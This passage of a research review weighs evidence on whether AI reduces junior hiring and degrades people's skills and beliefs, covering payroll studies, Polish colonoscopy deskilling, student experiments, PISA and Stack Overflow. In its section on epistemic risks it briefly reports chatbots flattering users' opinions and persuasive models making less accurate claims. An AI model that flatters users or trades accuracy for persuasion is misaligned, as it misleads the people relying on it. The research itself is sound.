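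In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso estimate that strongly attached workers in highly exposed occupations account for no more than about a third of the national slowdown since mid-2023, while workers in less exposed occupations account for about half. They attribute the unusual part of the decline to AI, but their data don't establish this, because anything else that hurt professional work after 2023 would produce the same pattern. Their exposure score also predates chatbots and measures the overlap between a job's tasks and older AI patents.

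These studies reach different conclusions about newcomers. Richmond economists Borovičková and Macaluso found only a modest decline in job finding among unemployed new entrants and set them aside. The main finding of *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed, concerns newcomers. They used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Layoffs had not risen among exposed workers aged 20 to 24, and those already unemployed were finding jobs at rates that tracked other groups. But fewer young people were moving directly from outside the labor force into exposed jobs. Among young people entering the labor force, the share who found such a job within the first month had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. Borovičková and Macaluso probably saw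 so little because a study that begins with the unemployed leaves out this direct route into work.

Atkinson and Yamco also identify a problem with unemployment statistics by occupation. The CPS records an unemployed person's most recent job, so a computer science graduate who never becomes a programmer but once worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker. Someone who has never worked has no occupation at all. They therefore chose not to sort the unemployed by exposure the way the Cleveland and Richmond economists did. That method works reasonably well for a laid-off accountant but badly for a new graduate.

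The share of unemployed people who have searched for at least six months is easy to compute and avoids the problem because it doesn't require occupation data. In the model, this share is (1 − f)⁶. When *f* falls from 25% to 20%, the share rises from 18% to 26%, an increase of nearly half, while the unemployment rate rises by only a quarter. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the share is higher than before the pandemic for most combinations of age and education, and that college graduates, once well protected, are losing some of their advantage. The long-term unemployment *rate*, however, has been stable since August 2025. Neither figure shows the cause, and both exclude people who have given up searching.

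### Why some studies find nothing

Fairlie and Wu looked for labor displacement among the graduates of 2026, where many people expected it. They measured unemployment in June, July and August among people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. They found no significant rise compared with the previous four summers, with older graduates, or with young people without degrees. They also counted the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who want a job but have not begun an active search, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

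The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, partly because of when the baseline starts. If AI had raised graduates' unemployment by one percentage point in 2023 and kept it there, the average of the four earlier summers would already include three-quarters of a point, and the comparison would show a rise of only a quarter of a point. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that the pandemic makes it difficult to choose a base year.

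Survey size is another limit. If a survey reached 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 8% were unemployed, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two summers by 1.2 points, so a rise would have to reach about 2.4 points to be statistically significant. The unemployment rate also misses graduates who take jobs outside their intended field. A graduate who wanted to be a junior analyst but now serves coffee counts as employed, but in the payroll study she would be missing from an exposed occupation.

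The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, studies the whole workforce. Its method, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, is to track the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release and the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure. In its analysis of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. This agrees with the first of the Stanford findings. It hardly tests the second, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. An 11% fall among the 57% of them in exposed jobs comes to at most

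0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.6%

of all employment, spread over three and a half years. Atkinson and Yamco made a similar calculation for unemployment. Even if every exposed job that young people lost had left someone unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 points.

The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with the Stanford study because it comes from better data. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. They therefore knew who used chatbots and which employers encouraged it, whereas the American studies mostly had to infer exposure from occupation.

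Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% if their employers encouraged use and 4% if not. The registers show that this entire difference existed before November 2022, so anyone relying on a single survey might have wrongly attributed it to chatbots. Using difference-in-differences, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%, even though many users reported saving time. However, by December 2024, users worked about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users in their latest occupation, which means they had changed occupations more often. Chatbots may have helped them switch, or people who had just switched may have found chatbots especially useful.

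The survey sampled workers employed in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so these results exclude people whom no employer had hired. The comparison of workplaces is more relevant to missing hires. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Hires, departures and job creation did not differ either.

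Something other than AI may have reduced hiring of the young everywhere, or AI may have affected employers whether or not they had adopted it. A firm that expects software to do junior work in two years may stop recruiting now, and it would count as a non-adopter in the comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard concede that such anticipation would push their estimates toward zero. They argue that other spillovers must be small, because adopters can hardly affect the rest of the market if their own hiring and wages have not changed, and because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of national earnings and hours. This argument is persuasive for earnings, but anticipation could still have reduced junior hiring, because it does not depend on adopters changing first.

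According to ProMarket, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied American résumé data on about 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and found, by contrast, that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment hardly changed. They inferred adoption from job advertisements that mention AI skills. Firms that post such advertisements may be unusual, since an employer can give everyone a chatbot without advertising for a specialist, and those that do advertise may be reorganizing in other ways.

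| Study | Group | Outcome | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25, ADP clients | Employment | Same age, less exposed jobs | Nov. 2022 to June 2026 | 19% shortfall |
| Kaymak | Workers by occupation | Unemployment, job finding | Less exposed occupations | Since late 2022 | Slower job finding |
| Atkinson and Yamco | Ages 20–24 | Employment and entry | Other ages and exposures | Nov. 2022 to Sept. 2025 | Small fall, through entry |
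| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment | Earlier summers, other groups | Summer 2026 | No significant rise |
| Yale Budget Lab | All workers | Employment, unemployment | Jobs by AI use | To Oct. 2026 | No clear link |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes in 11 occupations | Earnings, hours, hiring | Non-adopters | To Dec. 2024 | No effect from adoption |

Most of these findings can be true together. Employers can hire fewer young people into exposed jobs while overall employment holds up, existing workers keep their pay, and many of the people not hired find other work. The findings conflict on whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. The Danish result counts against the simplest explanation, that a firm buys a chatbot and then hires fewer graduates. But it covers a period before agents could carry out a day's work from one instruction, so it cannot rule out that explanation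 for 2026.

### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive credit discourages hiring, and a hiring freeze is hardest on people who don't yet have a job. Lodefalk found that job advertisements in Sweden began to fall when the central bank there raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared and so too early for it to be the cause. Employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell later, and the decline grew over time.

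To test this explanation for the American gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how strongly each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates. They applied the same approach to remote work and education:

| What the researchers held constant | Gap for ages 22–25, most versus least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
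| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 points |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and college share | −8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates began to fall. However, the estimates of sensitivity come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt software companies and consultancies.

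A more specific explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. If so, the gap should shrink when those companies are left out. It barely changed when the researchers excluded computer occupations, and shrank only slightly when they excluded technology firms. The same test addresses another possible explanation, a 2022 change in American tax law that made software development more expensive for companies. A decline caused by overhiring should also end once the surplus is gone, but this one had continued for more than three years by June 2026.

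Remote work is the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation for graduate unemployment. Junior employees learn from colleagues who sit near them, and a manager who can't train people remotely may prefer to hire someone experienced. According to the Associated Press' *Young and unemployed?* (2026), economists at the New York Fed compared occupations by whether people can do them remotely and concluded that remote work was the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work.

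The effects of AI and remote work are difficult to separate because jobs that can be done from home also tend to be exposed to AI. Only two such occupations fall in the least exposed fifth. Jobs with just one of these traits are therefore the most informative. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks are exposed to AI but must be on site, while family therapists can work remotely and have relatively little exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower employment growth for young workers in exposed occupations whether or not the work could be done remotely, which remote work alone would not predict. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link with AI weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson's team copied their method as closely as it could and still found a link with AI, so the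 results probably differ because the data do. AI and remote work may also reinforce each other, since firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

A last possibility is that young people are hurt most by a weak market in which firms neither hire nor fire. CIO Dive reports an analysis by William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the St. Louis Fed, who found that employment among people aged 18 to 24 fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, with no comparable decline among older workers. They describe AI's role as "narrow, early and age-specific." But a general freeze should hurt young people in all kinds of work, and in the payroll data, young people in occupations less exposed to AI gained jobs. A freeze could still hurt exposed occupations more because more of their workers start their first job after college, but the payroll data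 show a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree.

With all the controls in the last row of the table, the estimate's confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the remaining gap could be almost as large as the original one or zero. More months of the same payroll data will do little to separate causes that overlap so heavily across occupations.

### Data that would settle the question

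Better evidence would have to follow individual firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data as frequent records of all employment, with each worker's age and occupation. They could not add their own measures of AI adoption because ADP removes firms' identities from its data. Denmark has employment registers and has linked them to data on AI adoption once. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of that work, argues that statistical agencies should track employment and AI adoption together, since registers alone miss how work changes inside firms and surveys alone may overstate the effects.

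A useful linked file would contain the date when each employer began to use AI, the tasks it handed over, its vacancies, hires and departures by age, its remote-work policy and how fast it had grown during the pandemic. The rival explanations then make different predictions:

| Cause | Where junior hiring should fall most | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Teams that hand junior tasks to AI | The fall deepens as use grows |
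| Interest rates | Firms that depend on borrowing | Hiring recovers as rates fall |
| Overhiring | Firms that grew fastest in 2020–2022 | The fall ends once staffing is normal |
| Remote work | Teams that stayed remote | Hiring recovers where staff return to the office |

Firms choose when to adopt AI, so the first row needs a source of variation that they did not choose, such as a software supplier that adds AI features for customers on different dates. To detect hiring changes made in anticipation of AI, a survey could ask employers each quarter how many junior posts they plan to open and what they expect AI to do in two years. The questions have to come before the hiring decision, because afterward employers could blame AI for a decision they made for other reasons.

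Average base pay can fail to reveal labor displacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found little difference in base pay between exposed and less exposed workers, but base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. Reduced hiring can also raise average pay even when no one gets a raise. If a firm has ten young analysts on $60,000 and normally recruits ten more on $50,000, the average is $55,000. If it recruits only five, the average is about $56,700. Following the same people over time avoids this error, as does looking only at the starting pay of new hires. The Stanford researchers did both and found small differences. Hours also matter, since an employer can cut shifts without reducing headcount.

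Outcomes are hardest to obtain for people who were not hired. Missing a first job does lasting damage only if it leads to lower earnings or worse work later, and someone who graduated at 22 in 2023 will not turn 35 until 2036. Researchers could use tax and education records to follow complete graduating classes from before and after ChatGPT's release, including graduates who never entered an exposed occupation, and report their earnings and occupations after one, three and five years. If the later classes start in other work but catch up by the third year, the shortage of junior posts has only delayed them, but if they are still behind in the fifth year, it has begun to damage their careers.

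Until then, the timeliest indicator is the Canaries Dashboard, which is due to be updated every month with the main results of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Anyone can download the figures by occupation, but the payroll records behind them are confidential. ADP, which supports the Stanford lab financially, may review the paper to protect those records. Because the dashboard measures a gap between occupations, it should appear beside total employment and unemployment for the same ages, so that readers can distinguish young people who have gone into other occupations from those who have no work.

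## Detecting epistemic degradation

*Epistemic degradation* is a decline in people's or institutions' ability to form accurate beliefs, reason unaided and correct errors. It is harder to detect than lost jobs because few records from before ChatGPT show how well people could think. Some of these abilities may improve while others decline, so researchers have to measure them separately.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) describes three ways AI could cause such a decline. AI can persuade people of falsehoods, either when someone uses it for propaganda or when a chatbot flatters its users' opinions. It encourages *cognitive offloading*, or handing mental tasks to a tool, and people who do this constantly may lose the ability to do those tasks themselves. Finally, feedback loops can narrow the range of ideas, for example when people write with AI and companies train new models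 on what they wrote. Yang and colleagues also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, so the measures need to detect gains as well as losses.

| Outcome | Example of a measure | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Score on a supervised test without AI | Cognitive offloading |
| Accuracy and calibration of beliefs | Correct answers, compared with stated confidence | Persuasion |
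| Diversity of ideas | Similarity of different people's answers to an open question | Feedback loops |
| Upkeep of shared knowledge | Time until someone corrects an error in an online encyclopedia | Offloading and feedback loops |

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a student answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and is 65% sure of her answers on average. With a chatbot she gets 75 right but is 95% sure. She has become more accurate, but her overconfidence has grown from 5 to 20 percentage points, so she is less likely to look for the errors that remain.

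### Better with AI, worse without it

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains why people's work can improve while their skills decline. People learn partly through the effort of recalling facts, checking results and correcting mistakes. When an AI assistant takes over this effort, the work improves but the person loses the practice. AI companies' usage data show what people produce with AI, but not what they could do alone.

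Suppose that a doctor working alone finds 80 of every 100 growths. After a year with an AI assistant, she finds 90 with it and 70 without it. If the assistant is available for 95% of her patients, she finds on average

0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 89.

Her hospital's records would show only an improvement. Her average would fall below 80 only if the assistant were unavailable for more than half of her patients.

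Losing the ability to do a task without AI may not matter, as with arithmetic and calculators. The loss becomes a problem if the assistant fails, if the doctor has to catch its mistakes, or if trainees need the skill in order to learn something harder. Researchers need to test doctors both with and without AI to detect both the benefit and the loss of skill.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the colon to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one.

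Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopies. After that, the centers used the tool for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

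This before-and-after study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. Measured differences between the two groups of patients do not explain the result. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, and adjusting for such differences increased the estimated fall in the odds of detection from about 27% to 31%. But by the E-value formula, an unmeasured confounder would need associations of only about 1.9 with both the period and detection to explain the whole decline.

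Workload is one possible explanation. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the study also recorded 734 procedures with AI, so the total rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second three. If the same doctors were doing far more colonoscopies, they may have been tired or hurried. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which would have helped test this.

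Detection with AI was 25.3%, which was also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined and the tool only partly made up for it, or the second group of patients had fewer adenomas. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but there were too few to rule out a decline. There were also too few procedures per doctor to tell whether most of the 19 got worse or only a few did.

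If the loss of skill is real, it may also mean that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, suggested that doctors in such trials might have performed worse than usual without AI because they had grown used to it. For example, if AI raised detection from 28% to 30% while unaided detection fell to 22%, a trial would measure an eight-point benefit, although detection had risen by only two points.

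### 334,000 American colonoscopies

A much larger American study found a clear benefit. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes how the Veterans Health Administration provided AI devices to 42 randomly selected facilities. Researchers compared these with 97 other facilities, using about 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, for an estimated difference-in-differences gain of 4.9 percentage points.

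The study has the comparison group that the Polish study lacked, but it measured detection only when the device was available. Detection could have risen even if every doctor had become worse without the device. An editorial published with the study warned that trainees' poor skills might stay hidden until the devices were removed.

The two results are therefore compatible. Hospitals could test for both effects at once by switching the devices off on randomly chosen days and comparing detection on those days with detection before the devices arrived. Facilities that never had the devices would show how much detection had changed for other reasons.

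### A thousand students and fifteen fractions

Experiments on learning can assign access to AI at random, though usually for a short time. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics during four 90-minute sessions. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which everyone took unaided. A third group used a GPT-4 chatbot that was instructed to give hints instead of solutions. These students did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably worse.

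In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also makes people give up sooner. In their first experiment, adults solved 12 fraction problems, with some participants using a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

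Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the chatbot helped weaker participants pass, so they kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the control group. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment that screened people with an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for the control group, and skipped more questions.

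In the second experiment, the harm appeared mainly among the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among those who asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, which may distort the comparison. People who had the chatbot and ignored it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the control group, which had no chatbot. Ignoring the chatbot can't have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less motivated from the start.

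All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping a problem. The experiments show that a short period of AI help can reduce performance immediately afterward, but not that the effect lasts or accumulates.

Other trials lasted longer or found benefits. Fan reviews work by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, André Barcaui, Contractor and Reyes, and Kumar and colleagues:

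| Trial | Participants | Use of AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Software engineers | Help while learning an unfamiliar code library | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates | Unrestricted chatbot for studying | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | Access to an assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain remaining after a week |
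| Kumar and colleagues | 968 adults | Feedback on their own attempts at empathic communication | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

People tended to learn more when they did the thinking and AI explained or criticized, and less when AI did the work. The way they used AI plausibly caused the difference, but this is unproven because most of these trials let participants choose how to use it. For example, the students who gained most in Contractor and Reyes's trial had asked for explanations, but they may already have been better students. The research is also uneven. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical power.

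These experiments mostly involve people who are still learning, while the Polish doctors had mastered their skill decades earlier. Failing to acquire an ability is a different harm from losing one, so a study of one provides limited evidence about the other. Neither kind of experiment has followed people through years of heavy use. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from humanlike AI, notes that a well-known link between frequent AI use and weaker critical thinking is only a correlation.

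### Correcting false beliefs

AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue against it, while others discussed an unrelated subject. Among those who discussed the theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

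The same ability can mislead people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A survey that recorded only how many people changed their minds would not distinguish those who were misled from those who were accurately informed, so researchers have to compare people's beliefs with the facts. That limits them to questions that have a known answer or will have one later, such as what next year's inflation rate will be.

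Tests for epistemic degradation need to cover related beliefs as well as the one an AI system directly influenced. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes people who hold a belief mainly because an AI system endorsed it. The effect is sometimes confined to that belief and sometimes spreads to others. For example, a person who accepts a chatbot's false claim about one vaccine may come to distrust vaccines in general. A test with a single question on the subject would miss most of the change.

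### When everyone makes the same mistake

A population can become less accurate as a group even if AI makes every member more accurate. When people's errors are independent, they tend to cancel out in an average. If everyone consults the same model, they don't. For *n* people whose errors each have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with one another, the typical error of the group's average is

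σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n].

Suppose 100 people forecast next year's house prices. Without AI, each has a typical error of 10 points, and the correlation between their errors is 0.05. The average of their forecasts then has a typical error of about 2.4 points. With AI, each person's typical error falls to 8 points, but the correlation rises to 0.3. The typical error of the average rises to about 4.4 points, even though each person's forecasts have improved.

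Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar tension in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). They asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were more like one another. To detect this loss of variety outside the laboratory, researchers could give the same open question to a new sample of people each year and measure how similar the answers are.

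*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists two separate dangers: beliefs may become more alike across society, or AI may reinforce what each person already believes. If opinions converged within two political camps while the camps moved apart, the average similarity of opinions might stay the same, so researchers would have to measure similarity both within and between groups.

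People who never use AI still read AI-generated text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles. To detect the effects of this exposure, researchers need a baseline from before it became common, perhaps from old examination essays or archived letters to newspapers.

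### What school tests can and cannot show

The largest repeated test of unaided ability is PISA, which the OECD has given to 15-year-olds since 2000. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. Schleicher's *PISA 2025* (2026) reports that average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 25 points between 2018 and 2025, where 20 points is roughly a year of learning. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* found that 46% of students in member countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. These two figures alone don't show that chatbot use contributed to the decline.

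The timing is evidence against a simple connection. Reading scores had already fallen by about 11 of the 25 points by the 2022 round, which most students took before ChatGPT's release. They fell the other 14 points between 2022 and 2025, as the yearly decline accelerated from nearly 3 points to nearly 5. At the earlier rate, scores would have fallen about 8 points by 2025, which leaves about 6 unexplained. But the earlier period included the pandemic. If scores should have stopped falling once schools reopened, all 14 points are unexplained.

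Even that loss would not necessarily be due to AI. OECD (2026) describes average science scores as stable between 2022 and 2025, even though students use chatbots for science too. Schleicher also compared PISA with PIRLS, a reading test for children aged about 9 or 10. Most of the falls in PISA reading scores had already appeared in PIRLS when the children were younger. The last PIRLS tests in this comparison took place in 2021, so chatbots cannot have caused the declines seen in them. Longer screen time and less reading for pleasure are more likely causes of the early part of the trend.

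Students who used AI to summarize texts, do research or draft assignments scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not, though Schleicher acknowledges that struggling students may turn to AI more often. Students who used AI to help them learn once or twice a week did about as well as those who never used it that way. Students who regularly used AI for drafting scored 36 points lower in New Zealand but 24 points higher in Thailand.

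Countries where students used AI more tended to have lower science scores, but AI use accounted for only 16% of the variation between countries, and Singapore had both high use and some of the highest scores. Because the data compare countries rather than individual students, the correlation may have more to do with which countries adopted AI than with how AI affected their students.

Students also reported making less effort on the test than in 2018 or 2022. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of cases in which they read quickly and answered wrongly nearly doubled, to 9%. Some of the fall in scores may therefore reflect lower effort rather than lower ability. Lower effort would normally be treated as a flaw in the data, but if AI reduces persistence, as it may have done in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, lower effort could be part of the harm. PISA can't distinguish between these two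 explanations. The next results will also take longer to arrive, because PISA has moved from a three-year cycle to a four-year one, according to K-12 Dive.

The evidence on adults is mainly useful as a baseline. OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) reports on a survey of about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries. Since the first round, literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and had declined or stagnated in most other countries. Immigration explains part of the decline in some places. OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* dates the two rounds to 2012–2017 and 2023, so nearly all of the change came before most adults could have used a chatbot. Researchers could compare a future round with the 2023 results, but rounds about a decade apart are too infrequent to give an early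 warning.

Learning platforms with built-in tests can provide faster evidence. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on one such platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could answer. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. A school that relied on unsupervised homework would have concluded that its students were improving.

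### Questions that programmers no longer ask

People also depend on knowledge that strangers maintain for free. Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites an earlier finding that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Reddit, where people go more for conversation, had no comparable decline.

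*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined which questions had disappeared. The researchers used AI to sort 54,600 sampled questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in popular topics, on which the models had the most training data. The researchers found no such shift in topics when they repeated the topic analysis for 2019 to 2022.

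These figures are shares, so they can rise even when people ask fewer hard questions. For example, if weekly questions fell from 1,000 to 250 while the hard share rose from 15% to 54%, the number of hard questions would drop from 150 to 135. Han and colleagues also treat what remains on the site as mostly human writing, because Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content in December 2022. The ban may have been only partly effective, since *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found words typical of AI in about 14% more answers than expected across the wider Stack Exchange network.

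A drop in easy questions on Stack Overflow may do no harm. A beginner who asks a chatbot instead of posting a common question again saves everyone effort. The danger is that solutions to new problems might now stay in private conversations. Earlier language models learned programming partly from Stack Overflow, and OpenAI has had an agreement to use its content since 2024. If people stop publishing solutions, later models may have less to learn from. A useful indicator would therefore be the share of questions about newly released software that receive a tested public answer within a month, since the number of questions alone is weak evidence of whether anyone is maintaining the archive.

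The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared language editions where ChatGPT was available with those where it was not. The number of editors did not change significantly in most languages. Edits fell significantly in four languages, but ChatGPT was unavailable in three of them, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that editing changed little for new articles that resembled ChatGPT's output and increased for those that did not. Neither pattern suggests that volunteers stopped contributing.

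Wikipedia's accuracy could still decline. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the encyclopedia has lost many readers to chatbots and search summaries. The Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors. Visits are an early indicator of that risk, but the important outcome is whether articles stay accurate. Researchers could check a random sample of articles against reliable sources every year and record how long errors remain. Planting false statements to time their removal would be quicker, but it would damage the encyclopedia.

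### A yearly test with and without AI

None of the existing surveys tests the same people both with and without AI. A statistical agency could do this every year with a random sample of the population, including people who never use AI, and add a new group of 16-year-olds each time. People get better at similar tests with practice, which could hide changes, so the agency would also compare each new group with earlier groups at the same age.

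| Outcome | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Read a long text and solve problems with several steps | Share correct |
| Error correction | Check a report that contains known mistakes | Share of mistakes found |
| Beliefs | Answer factual questions and state a confidence level | Accuracy and overconfidence |
| Diversity | Suggest solutions to a local problem | Similarity to other people's answers |

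Every participant would do each kind of task both with and without AI. The unaided part should come first, on a separate day, because even a few minutes of AI help can affect what people do next. The agency would prepare two sets of questions and randomly assign half the participants to answer the first set unaided and the other half to answer it with AI. Otherwise, a difference between the aided and unaided scores might only mean that one set was easier. The agency must also supervise the unaided part, because without supervision the scores may only reflect who used AI anyway.

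When participants work with AI, some tasks should include questions that the model answers wrongly. A participant who accepts every answer would do well on an ordinary test, so only these questions would show whether she can still catch a mistake.

The agency could separate effort from ability by paying a random half of the participants for correct answers. If unaided scores fell over several years only among the unpaid participants, people would still have the skill but be less willing to use it. If scores fell equally in both groups, a loss of ability would be more likely.

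Models will also improve between rounds, which could hide changes in users' abilities. The agency should keep a copy of an open-weight model and test some participants with that copy and others with a current product. Suppose that between 2027 and 2030 the average score rises from 70 to 85 with current models, but falls from 70 to 66 with the saved 2027 model and from 60 to 55 without AI. Better models would explain the rise, while people would have become worse at working both alone and with the same model.

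Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a change of 0.1 between two separate groups takes about 1,570 people in each, and the agency would need several times that number to report results by age and education. Specialists need their own tests, since a national sample would include hardly any endoscopists. Hospitals could show endoscopists recorded colonoscopies, with and without the AI markings, and count the growths they find.

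Falling scores would not identify the cause. The agency could offer a randomly chosen part of the panel an assistant that gives hints before answers, then compare their unaided scores a year later with those of people not offered it. It should count everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, because people who accept are likely to differ from those who don't. The comparison would show whether this kind of assistant protects unaided skill, even without a group that had avoided AI altogether.

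## Detecting power concentration

No record shows who controls important decisions in the way that payroll records can show missing hires or an exam can show fading skills. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Fewer people can come to control important decisions while everyone keeps the same vote and job title and earns a rising income.

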